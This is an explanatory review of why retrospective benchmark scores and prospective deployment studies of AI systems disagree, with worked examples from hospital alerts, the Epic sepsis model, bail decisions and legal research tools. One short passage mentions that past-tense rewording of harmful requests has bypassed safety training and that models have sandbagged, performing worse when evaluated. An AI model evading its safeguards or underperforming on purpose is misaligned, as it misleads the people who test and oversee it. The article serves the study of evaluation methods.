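# What prospective deployment studies reveal that retrospective AI evaluations miss

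## What retrospective and prospective evaluations measure

A retrospective evaluation scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system on cases collected earlier, whose answers the evaluators already know. A prospective study fixes its plan first and then follows new cases as they arrive. Retrospective evaluations cost far less and take hours instead of months, and anyone with the same data can repeat them. Prospective studies are scarce even in radiology, which has more AI products than any other branch of medicine. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 421 recent papers on products certified for the European market and found that 66 (16%) used a prospective design.

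The two kinds of study sometimes disagree about the same system. Often, though, they were not measuring the same thing to begin with.

### One alert, five questions

Take an invented hospital alert. Every morning a program reads each inpatient's blood tests, drugs and vital signs, and estimates the chance that the patient's kidneys will start to fail within two days. Above a set score it messages the ward doctor, who can stop a drug that harms the kidneys or order fluids. A hospital thinking of buying the alert could ask:

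1. Is it right on stored cases?
2. Is it right on live cases?
3. Do staff act on it?
4. Do their decisions improve?
5. Do patients do better?

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A kidney-failure alert may identify most of the affected patients in last year's records but fail on the live ward because the morning's blood results reach the database an hour after the program runs. It may work on live data, but doctors may have muted it in the second week. A doctor who reads the alert may stop a drug that the patient needed, or may respond correctly but too late to help.

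A large improvement on stored records can make little difference to patients. In a hypothetical case, an alert catches 80% of coming kidney failures, doctors act on half of those warnings, and acting prevents one failure in four. The alert then prevents 10% of all failures (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). Raising the catch rate to 90% would look like a large advance on stored records, but the alert would still prevent only about 11% of failures.

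The best-known form of retrospective evaluation is the benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes benchmarks as standardised tests that compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. Designers choose the tasks to represent real use, but the answers already exist before the system starts. A benchmark therefore answers only the first question. Adding harder cases, or records from forty hospitals, improves that answer but doesn't address the other four questions.

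Radiologists have had a similar hierarchy since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of evidence for diagnostic imaging. The version that Antonissen and colleagues use starts with technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, moves on to effects on diagnosis, treatment and patients, and ends with costs for society. Of the 421 recent papers, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy and about 24% measured something at a higher level.

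### Measures of accuracy

Evaluators count right and wrong answers the same way whether the cases are stored or live. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a screening test for a heart disorder in 1,000 people, 200 of whom have it. The middle column below gives the paper's counts. The right-hand column shows what the counts would be for the same test if only 40 of the 1,000 people had the disorder.

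| | 200 in 1,000 have it | 40 in 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 160 | 32 |
| True cases missed | 40 | 8 |
| Non-cases flagged | 100 | 120 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 700 | 840 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.5% | 21% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 160 of 200. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 700 of 800. Both are the same in each column. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it drops from 160 of 260 to 32 of 152 because the disorder is rarer. If a developer tests the kidney alert on stored records in which kidney failure is more common than on the ward, a much larger share of alarms will be correct in the test than on the ward, even if the alert has the same sensitivity and specificity in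 both places.

Most systems produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a system ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It doesn't show how many false alarms a ward will get. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a model live on 26,864 hospital stays at the University of Michigan to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.767. But only 0.7% of the stays ended in infection, and at the chosen threshold only 2.6% of alarms were correct (the positive predictive value), or about 37 false alarms for every real one.

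### Study designs

Suppose the hospital runs the kidney alert on live data but sends the messages to no one. This is a silent trial, which *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) defines as testing a model on patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. A silent trial answers the question about live cases. It also reveals practical facts that stored records don't show, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists several: whether the data are available when the program needs them, how long an answer takes, and how many alerts staff would receive. Hiding the output also keeps the alert from changing the outcomes it is tested against, since a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the failure it predicted (an effect called performative prediction). But because nobody acts on the alerts, a silent trial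 cannot answer the last three questions.

Measuring an alert's effects on staff and patients requires some staff to see it and others to work without it. A randomised controlled trial assigns patients, staff or whole wards to one of these two groups by chance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so investigators can attribute a later difference between them to the alert if it is larger than chance would produce. Such a trial can show whether staff act on the alert, whether decisions improve and whether patients do better, provided that each of these is measured. A field experiment is a randomised trial inside an organisation's ordinary work, as when a company randomly assigns real job applicants to an AI interviewer or a human one.

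Without randomisation, a rule can sometimes do nearly the same job. Suppose the kidney alert messages doctors only when a patient's score reaches 60. Patients who score 59 and patients who score 61 are nearly alike, but only the second group's doctors get the message, so a jump in outcomes at 60 probably comes from the message. Researchers call this a natural experiment. A staggered roll-out, ward by ward, can serve the same purpose. Natural experiments can address the same three questions as a randomised trial, but the evidence is weaker because the researcher has to argue that nothing else changes at the cutoff, and the result holds only for patients near it. Researchers often analyse them from old records, so many are not strictly prospective. They still belong with the prospective evidence because the system was in use and people were responding to it.

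Published papers use these terms more loosely. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026) objects that researchers use "external validation" and "prospective validation" interchangeably, although external validation only means testing on data from another institution, which may be years old. The review also ranks prospective validation as the highest level of evidence for clinical utility. That ranking is too high, because a silent trial is prospective but by design has no clinical effect to measure.

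Even a prospective study in which staff see the AI's output may not measure what happens to patients. Investigators often use a proxy outcome, which is easy to measure and stands in for the result that matters. For the kidney alert, a proxy might be how many doctors order a urine test within an hour of the message. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial. Thirty of the 34 trials were prospective, but the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another proxy in 28 of the 34, workflow in three, and patient outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life in three. These counts are probably a little low, because the search relied on trial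 numbers in the FDA's device summaries and would have missed trials not listed there. Proxies are also more practical in small trials. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, which leaves little chance of detecting a modest change in deaths.

One common design combines features of retrospective and prospective evaluation. For example, a researcher writes fifty fictional patient histories, recruits real doctors and lets a random half of them use the AI. The doctors' behaviour is new and unscripted, so the trial can measure whether they take the advice and whether their answers improve. But the right answers are fixed in advance, no data feed can fail, and no patient gets better or worse. Unlike a benchmark, these experiments still measure how well people perform with the AI's help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own was not a reliable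 guide to that performance.

### Paired and unpaired comparisons

To show that a system does worse in use than on stored cases, one needs a paired comparison, which evaluates the same system both ways on the same task with the same measure. Ötles and colleagues define the "performance gap" as the retrospective score minus the prospective one, and illustrate it with their infection model.

The team trained the model on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Its AUROC was 0.778 on stored records from July 2019 to June 2020. They then ran it silently on live data for the following year, and its AUROC was 0.767, a drop of 0.011. Between the two scores, a year had passed, with a pandemic in it, and the data source had changed from a cleaned research database to a near-real-time feed. To separate these effects, the team waited until the research database had caught up, extracted the second year's patients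 from it and scored them again. This time the AUROC was 0.783. The passage of time therefore accounts for a gain of 0.005 (from 0.778 to 0.783), and the live feed for a loss of 0.016 (from 0.783 to 0.767).

These differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. By another measure, the Brier score, performance worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Most of the worsening came with the change of year, since the re-extracted records gave 0.186.

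The gap between a model's retrospective and prospective results can be large. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out stored images but 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than guessing. In the trial it flagged every kidney, giving it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The new patients were younger and had more right-sided kidney problems, as the team first suspected, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the stored images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC on the same patients rose to 0.85. Without both sets of results to compare, a reader might have attributed the failure to a medical cause rather than to file handling.

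Many published contrasts between benchmark and real-world results are not matched pairs. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect 28 deployment cases in which, they argue, strong benchmark results did not turn into real-world usefulness. One case contrasts code-writing systems' high scores on pass@k, which checks whether any of *k* attempts at a program passes its tests, with a finding that nearly 40% of generated solutions had security holes. A system can produce both results without having deteriorated, because passing tests and being secure are different properties. Another case is a widely used sepsis alert that missed 67% of cases despite strong internal validation. The outside team studied different patients from the developer's, so some of the difference may come from the hospitals. *Targeted validation* (2022) calls this problem the "validation gap":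 a result from one hospital is only indirect evidence about another, and anyone who applies it there has to state their assumptions. The 28 cases make a good argument that benchmarks leave out things people care about, but they cannot be used to measure how far a score falls in use.

A benchmark result can be compared directly with a randomised trial result only if both concern the same quantity. If a kidney alert has an AUROC of 0.9 on stored records and does not change the death rate in a trial, subtracting one result from the other is meaningless. A direct comparison would be possible if the developer estimated from old records that the alert would prevent 10% of kidney failures, and the trial then found that it prevented 3%.

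### The "evaluation gap"

For general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Ötles and colleagues calculate their performance gap by subtraction, but the evaluation gap is a judgment about a body of evidence and covers several different faults.

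One problem is that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure. On multiple-choice questions, a model can reach the right option by a shortcut, so the evaluation can fail before any deployment. Another is that even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues' assessment describes language models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The assessment takes this to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the errors by altering models and testing them, so a better-chosen test did catch the problem. The assessment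 also cites a more relevant medical study, in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

The remaining fault is that testers cannot foresee every way people will use a model. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around safety training.

Bengio and colleagues write that tests before deployment often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. Tests of dangerous abilities can err in the other direction. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, so a low score may understate what the model can do.

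## Why the two can disagree when both are done correctly

Some disagreements between stored-case and live results come from mistakes, such as the mismatched image format that broke the model for infants' kidneys. But a retrospective evaluation and a prospective study of the same system can disagree even when both are done correctly. The worked examples below show how, using simple arithmetic and invented numbers.

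### Rarity

The share of the kidney alert's alarms that are correct depends on how common true cases are, as with the heart-disorder test. Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. An alarm then multiplies the odds that a patient is a true case by eight (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If 30% of the patients in a stored dataset are true cases, the odds rise from 30:70 to 240:70, so 77% of alarms are correct (the positive predictive value). On a ward where 2% are true cases, the odds rise from 2:98 to 16:98, so 14% of alarms are correct.

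Developers have a decent reason to build a dataset in which 30% of cases are positive. Estimating sensitivity takes many true cases, and when the condition is rare, oversampling is the easiest way to get them. The resulting sensitivity and specificity can be sound. But for 77% of alerts on the ward to be correct at the same sensitivity, the alert would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

The discrepancy caused by a difference in prevalence is the easiest to foresee, because anyone who knows how common the condition is on the ward can calculate it in advance. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not if the retrospective cases were severe and obvious and the ward's are mild.

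### Outcomes that nobody observed

A retrospective evaluation can score a prediction only if the record contains the outcome, and a past decision often determined whether it does. A court learns whether a defendant skips a hearing only if the judge released that person. An employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem in machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that Begg and Greenes described a closely related problem in medical statistics in 1983, "verification bias", which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test.

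The standard way to state the problem uses potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a person under each possible decision. D is 0 if the judge releases a defendant and 1 if the judge detains them. Y(0) is 1 if the defendant would miss court after being released and 0 if they would appear. Every defendant has a Y(0), including those in jail, but the record contains it only when D = 0.

In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, the judge releases 700, and 70 of them (10%) miss court. An algorithm run on the old files would have released 750. The judge also released 650 of those, of whom 50 missed court, and detained the other 100. The files can't show whether those 100 would have appeared. If all of them would have, the algorithm's failure rate is 50 in 750, or 6.7%, which is lower than the judge's. If none would have, it is 150 in 750, or 20%.

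The missing data are lopsided. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from advising a microlender as a graduate student. Repayment data could be used to check the model's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those applicants had not received loans. The more lenient decisions were the ones that mattered for widening access to credit.

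Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files if the judge knew nothing beyond the file. But judges also see the defendant and hear the lawyers, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information makes evaluations misleading. Researchers can get a single answer by assuming that the file captures everything relevant and that judges release at least some defendants of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives results under those assumptions, and it also derives ranges of possible answers for cases where the judge knew more than the algorithm.

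Lakkaraju and colleagues instead proposed using the differences between judges, in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, who releases 90% of the caseload. The algorithm selects the riskiest of them to detain until 70% of the caseload remains free. Researchers then compare failures among those still free with failures among the defendants released by a judge who releases 70%. The court has already recorded every outcome required for this comparison. The comparison is fair only if the two judges handle similar cases, and the method cannot evaluate the algorithm on the 10% of defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

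A prospective study can recover more, without letting the algorithm decide anything. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a design in which chance determines the cases where the judge sees the algorithm's advice, and they apply it to a bail trial in Wisconsin. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the results might look like this:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Difference |
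|---|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Released, came to court | 630 | 654 | +24 |
| Detained, would have missed court | unknown | unknown | +4 |
| Detained, would have come to court | unknown | unknown | −24 |

Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same number of people who would come to court if released. If 24 more of them are free in the advice group, 24 fewer are in jail. Wrong releases fall by 4 and wrong detentions by 24, so advice prevents 28 errors per 1,000 defendants. The total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

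The result depends on the advice affecting defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges read the risk score aloud and defendants changed their behaviour. The trial also gives only a range for how the algorithm would do on its own, because judges made the decisions in both groups. D'Amour shows that when the algorithm is compared with a single group and both kinds of error count equally, the range is twice as wide as the share of cases where the judge detained and the algorithm would have released. If that share is 100 in 1,000, as in the old files above, the range spans 20 percentage points. Combining the two groups narrows it.

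### What the record contained at the time

Stored records are a later, cleaned-up version of the data staff had at the time. For example, a nurse draws blood at 6:00, the laboratory reports a result at 7:40, and someone corrects it at noon. The database may hold the corrected result with a timestamp of 6:00. An evaluator who tests the kidney alert "as of 7:00" then gives it a result that nobody had until noon.

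A retrospective evaluation can use data that was not yet available when the prediction would have been made. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a paper on electricity data, cites 2002 work by the economists Stark and Croushore showing that forecast errors can look deceptively small when researchers score forecasts on revised figures instead of those first published. At the University of Michigan, Ötles and colleagues found that data typically took between a day and a week to reach the research database. Even their live feed lagged by up to eight hours, because staff may take a full nursing shift to enter non-urgent information. Staff may also backdate vital signs, so a reading's stored timestamp can be earlier than the time anyone could have used it.

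Using information from after the prediction time is a plain error, though a common one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that used MIMIC, a widely used hospital database, to predict outcomes within the same admission. In 37 of them, the researchers used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after discharge. The remedy is to reconstruct exactly what data was available at the time of prediction. Some electricity forecasters, for example, leave out one set of prices because the market publishes it two months late.

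A record can be available when an alert runs and still make a retrospective evaluation misleading. Suppose a doctor is worried about a patient's kidneys and orders an extra blood test at 3:00. An alert that runs at 7:00 can legitimately use that order, which is an excellent predictor because worried doctors are often right. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from leakage. The information is available on time, but it exists only because someone already suspected the problem. An alert that relies on it may be accurate but come too late to give clinicians new information.

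Traces of staff activity can carry a lot of information about a patient's outcome. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic data, information available at admission and the charges recorded on the first day. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, the models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published results for models that use the full record. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected something staff haven't, though this result doesn't prove that full-record models rely on the same traces.

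A more direct test is to score only the predictions made before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Yang and colleagues report that this lowered the AUROC of an early version of one widely used sepsis alert from 0.62 to 0.47, but that of an updated version by only about 0.02. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients are included, so the drop does not isolate how much the model relied on information from staff's actions.

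The problem appears when someone counts the alarms for patients whom doctors weren't already treating. A silent trial would not expose it, because staff keep ordering tests while the alert runs unseen, and its accuracy stays high.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Once doctors can see the kidney alert, its predictions can influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative".

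Suppose the alert flags 100 patients who each have a 50% risk of kidney failure if untreated. In a silent trial, where doctors don't see the alerts, about 50 of the patients develop kidney failure, and the alert looks accurate. When the hospital turns the messages on, doctors treat all 100 patients, the treatment prevents 60% of the failures, and only about 20 patients develop kidney failure. The alert's positive predictive value drops from 50% to 20% because it led doctors to prevent about 30 failures, but anyone monitoring accuracy alone would conclude that the alert had got worse.

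Retraining the model on the new outcomes can then undo the benefit. The model learns that patients like these have a 20% risk. If the alarm threshold is 30%, it stops flagging them, doctors stop treating them, and the risk goes back to 50% until the next retraining brings the alarms back. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which retraining alternates like this forever. They also prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model affect outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved.

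A forecast can account for its own effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the debate over such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would necessarily invalidate themselves. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that some forecast will come true even after publication, provided the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. In the hospital example, suppose doctors treat a share of flagged patients equal to the announced risk, *p*. The event rate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6*p*), which equals *p* at about 38%, so a hospital that announces 38% will see that rate. Treating every flagged patient would lower the rate to 20%, so the forecast that comes true is not the one that helps patients most.

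Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

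An example with 100 patients of each kind shows why monitoring would miss this. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Under the old policy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new one, 20 more patients die, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart. In their simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

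They also worked out when a change in AUROC after deployment means harm:

| Whom the new policy treats | Policy before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

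The table describes a deliberately simple case with two kinds of patient, one treatment and no other change in who arrives or how doctors care for them. Real hospitals are more complicated, and a falling AUROC there may only mean that the model is out of date. But the simple case is enough to show that a high AUROC after deployment does not always mean the deployment is going well.

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the event. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment made no difference. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other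 caregivers' patients, which doesn't require interpreting the accuracy figures.

### Losses between detection and benefit

A randomised trial measures the right thing, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients will have a bad event. The alert detects 80% of these, or 16. Staff already knew about half of them, so the alert identifies 8 new patients. Staff act on 60% of those alerts, or 4.8, and treatment prevents the event in a quarter of these cases. The alert therefore averts 1.2 events per 1,000 patients, lowering the event rate from 2.0% to 1.88%.

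The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) at the usual 5% significance level. For 2.0% and 1.88% it gives about 207,000 patients per arm. The difference between the rates enters as a square, so every loss along the chain is expensive. If the alert found every event, all of them were news to staff and staff always acted, the rate would fall to 1.5%, and about 10,800 patients per arm would do.

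Even a trial with 5,000 patients per arm would have only about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result, because we would expect 100 events in one arm and 94 in the other. If the trial observed exactly the true effect, its 95% confidence interval would still run from a fall of 0.66 percentage points to a rise of 0.42, a range that includes both an alert that prevents a third of all events and one that does serious harm. We could therefore learn almost nothing from a null result about whether the stored-case accuracy was real.

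An inconclusive trial doesn't show that the alert is worth using either. At the 90% specificity used earlier, the alert raises 114 alarms per 1,000 patients, or 95 for each event averted, and a hospital could reasonably decide that the benefit doesn't justify that many alarms. The trial becomes much more useful if the investigators also record each step between the alarm and the patient's outcome. For example, if staff acted on 5% of alarms when the plan assumed 60%, the hospital knows to investigate why staff didn't respond to the rest.

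### True results that do not combine

Multiplying these percentages is valid only if each one applies to the cases that the previous step passes on. The 25% has to be the effect of treatment in patients whom the alert found and the staff had missed. These patients may be less sick than those in the trial that produced the 25%, or too sick to benefit. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point that evidence that supports two claims separately may not support the claim that combines them.

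One of Reynolds's examples concerns legal research. A model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers who review drafts from an AI research tool catch 99% of the fabricated citations. These results don't show that reviewed memos are reliable. Both could be true even if the tool failed to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, leaving a fifth of the finished memos seriously defective. The benchmark supplied the texts, so it didn't test the search for them, and the lawyers were looking for fake citations, not missing ones.

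Some vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Retrospective and prospective studies can disagree even when they measure the same thing, as another example from Reynolds shows. Several systems draft memos for the same requests, those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of the defective drafts overall. Suppose a weak system produces 180 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 176 of them. A strong system produces 20, mostly with omissions, and reviewers catch 4. Together that is 180 caught out of 200, or 90%. Applying this average to the strong system predicts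 2 defective memos after review, but 16 remain, four times as many as the weak system leaves.

The correct calculation is

P(final defect | score) = P(draft defect | score) × P(reviewers miss it | draft defect, score)

and the shortcut drops the score from the last term. That is safe only if reviewers are equally good at catching every system's mistakes. There is reason to doubt it, since a better system's remaining errors may well be the ones that are hard to see.

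Reynolds often prefers to skip the chain. A law firm can run its own requests through the tool and the review it plans to use, then count the defects in the finished memos. The count would support using that version of the tool for those kinds of request. It would not show that the benchmark had predicted anything. The firm would also need to count again after a material change to the model, the database or the review.

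## Observing medical AI on live cases

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that rescored each patient's sepsis risk several times an hour, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Yang and colleagues.

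In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at its own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold it detected only a third of the sepsis cases and raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. (The 18% includes correct alarms, although Mondal and Bhardwaj report it as the share of patients with an incorrect one.) About 12% of the alarms were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

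Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the team thought were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The choice of which predictions to count mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time counting only predictions made before a different cutoff.

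| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign that staff were treating or testing for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks excellent, but the other two show the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 already mentioned. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, and the model's first version used antibiotics as an input.

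These results are now partly out of date. In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from many small decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

The second version has done much better on live cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each one switched on the new model. Epic itself reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

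| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The developer's claim held up this time, and two of the four systems exceeded it. But one hospital still couldn't copy another's threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, where the team had to lower it to 14 to catch as many. The alerts also remain a burden, because unless the hospital silenced repeats, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 of them for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

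Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. First, Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that window. These were nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and from a patient's point of view they are misses. Second, doctors could see the alerts. The study counted patients as septic partly based on orders for cultures and antibiotics, and a doctor who sees an alert is more likely to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change when the new model arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This is fairly reassuring, though it can't rule out a small effect.

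The improvement over the first version looks real, since it held at all four systems. Among the cases the new model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first showed suspicion, depending on the site. The study wasn't designed to determine whether more patients survived.

Epic's other tools have performed more ordinarily. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside validations covering 2.3 million patients, and TechTarget reports that no Epic model had an average AUROC above 0.79. The researchers' search ended in August 2025, so it did not include the four-system study.

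### Running a silent trial

A hospital can learn much of this before anyone sees an alert. For the invented kidney alert, a silent trial would go roughly like this:

1. The team fixes the model version, the alarm threshold, the definition of kidney failure and the length of the trial.
2. Engineers connect the program to the live data feed and let it run at its usual hour. Its output goes to a log that ward staff can't open.
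3. For every prediction, the log keeps the score, the time and a copy of each input as it stood at that moment.
4. When the outcomes are in, people who haven't seen the scores decide which patients had kidney failure.
5. The team calculates the same measures as in the retrospective test, and counts how many alarms each ward would have received per day.
6. Months later, the team pulls the same patients from the research database and scores them again, as Ötles and colleagues did with their infection model.

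The saved inputs are the most useful part. If the laboratory renames its potassium test on Tuesday and the program no longer recognises it, the scores may still look normal, because many programs fill a blank with an average value without warning. The log will show that potassium has been blank since Tuesday. The sixth step reveals late data. If a patient's score for 7:00 is 35 in the live log and 70 in the research database, the database probably contains something that hadn't arrived by 7:00.

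A silent trial can also catch drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practices change, if it runs long enough. A six-week summer trial can't show how accurate the AI is during the winter flu season, and if an outcome is rare, the monthly figures may not be reliable until the trial has run for a year.

Because nobody acts on the hidden output, an alert that would cause harm can look like a success. The log records a correct alarm even if doctors who saw it would have stopped a drug the patient badly needs. The team also has to decide beforehand what to do when the program flags a patient who is plainly in danger and untreated. Alerting the doctors would compromise the measurement a little, but most people would want the team to do it.

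Silent testing is harder once a hospital relies on a model's alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the hospitals needed a working alert for patient care, so the new version stayed on while the old one ran hidden in the background. In this silent run, the old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had originally reported. The comparison between versions isn't quite fair, because the new version's visible alerts could prompt orders that made its predictions look correct, while the old version's hidden alerts could not. I doubt this explains the gap between versions, which appeared at every site.

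Closely matched pairs of stored and live results are still uncommon. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reports one from a group of 12 hospitals, where a simple regression model had an AUROC of 0.87 on later stored records and 0.85 in real time. The model was in use as decision support, so this wasn't a strictly silent trial, and its predicted risks needed recalibrating. Still, the drop of 0.02 is close to what Ötles and colleagues found and far smaller than the kidney ultrasound model's drop. Of the 20 emergency-department studies whose evaluations Saleem and colleagues could compare, eight included live or prospective testing and seven relied on retrospective validation alone.

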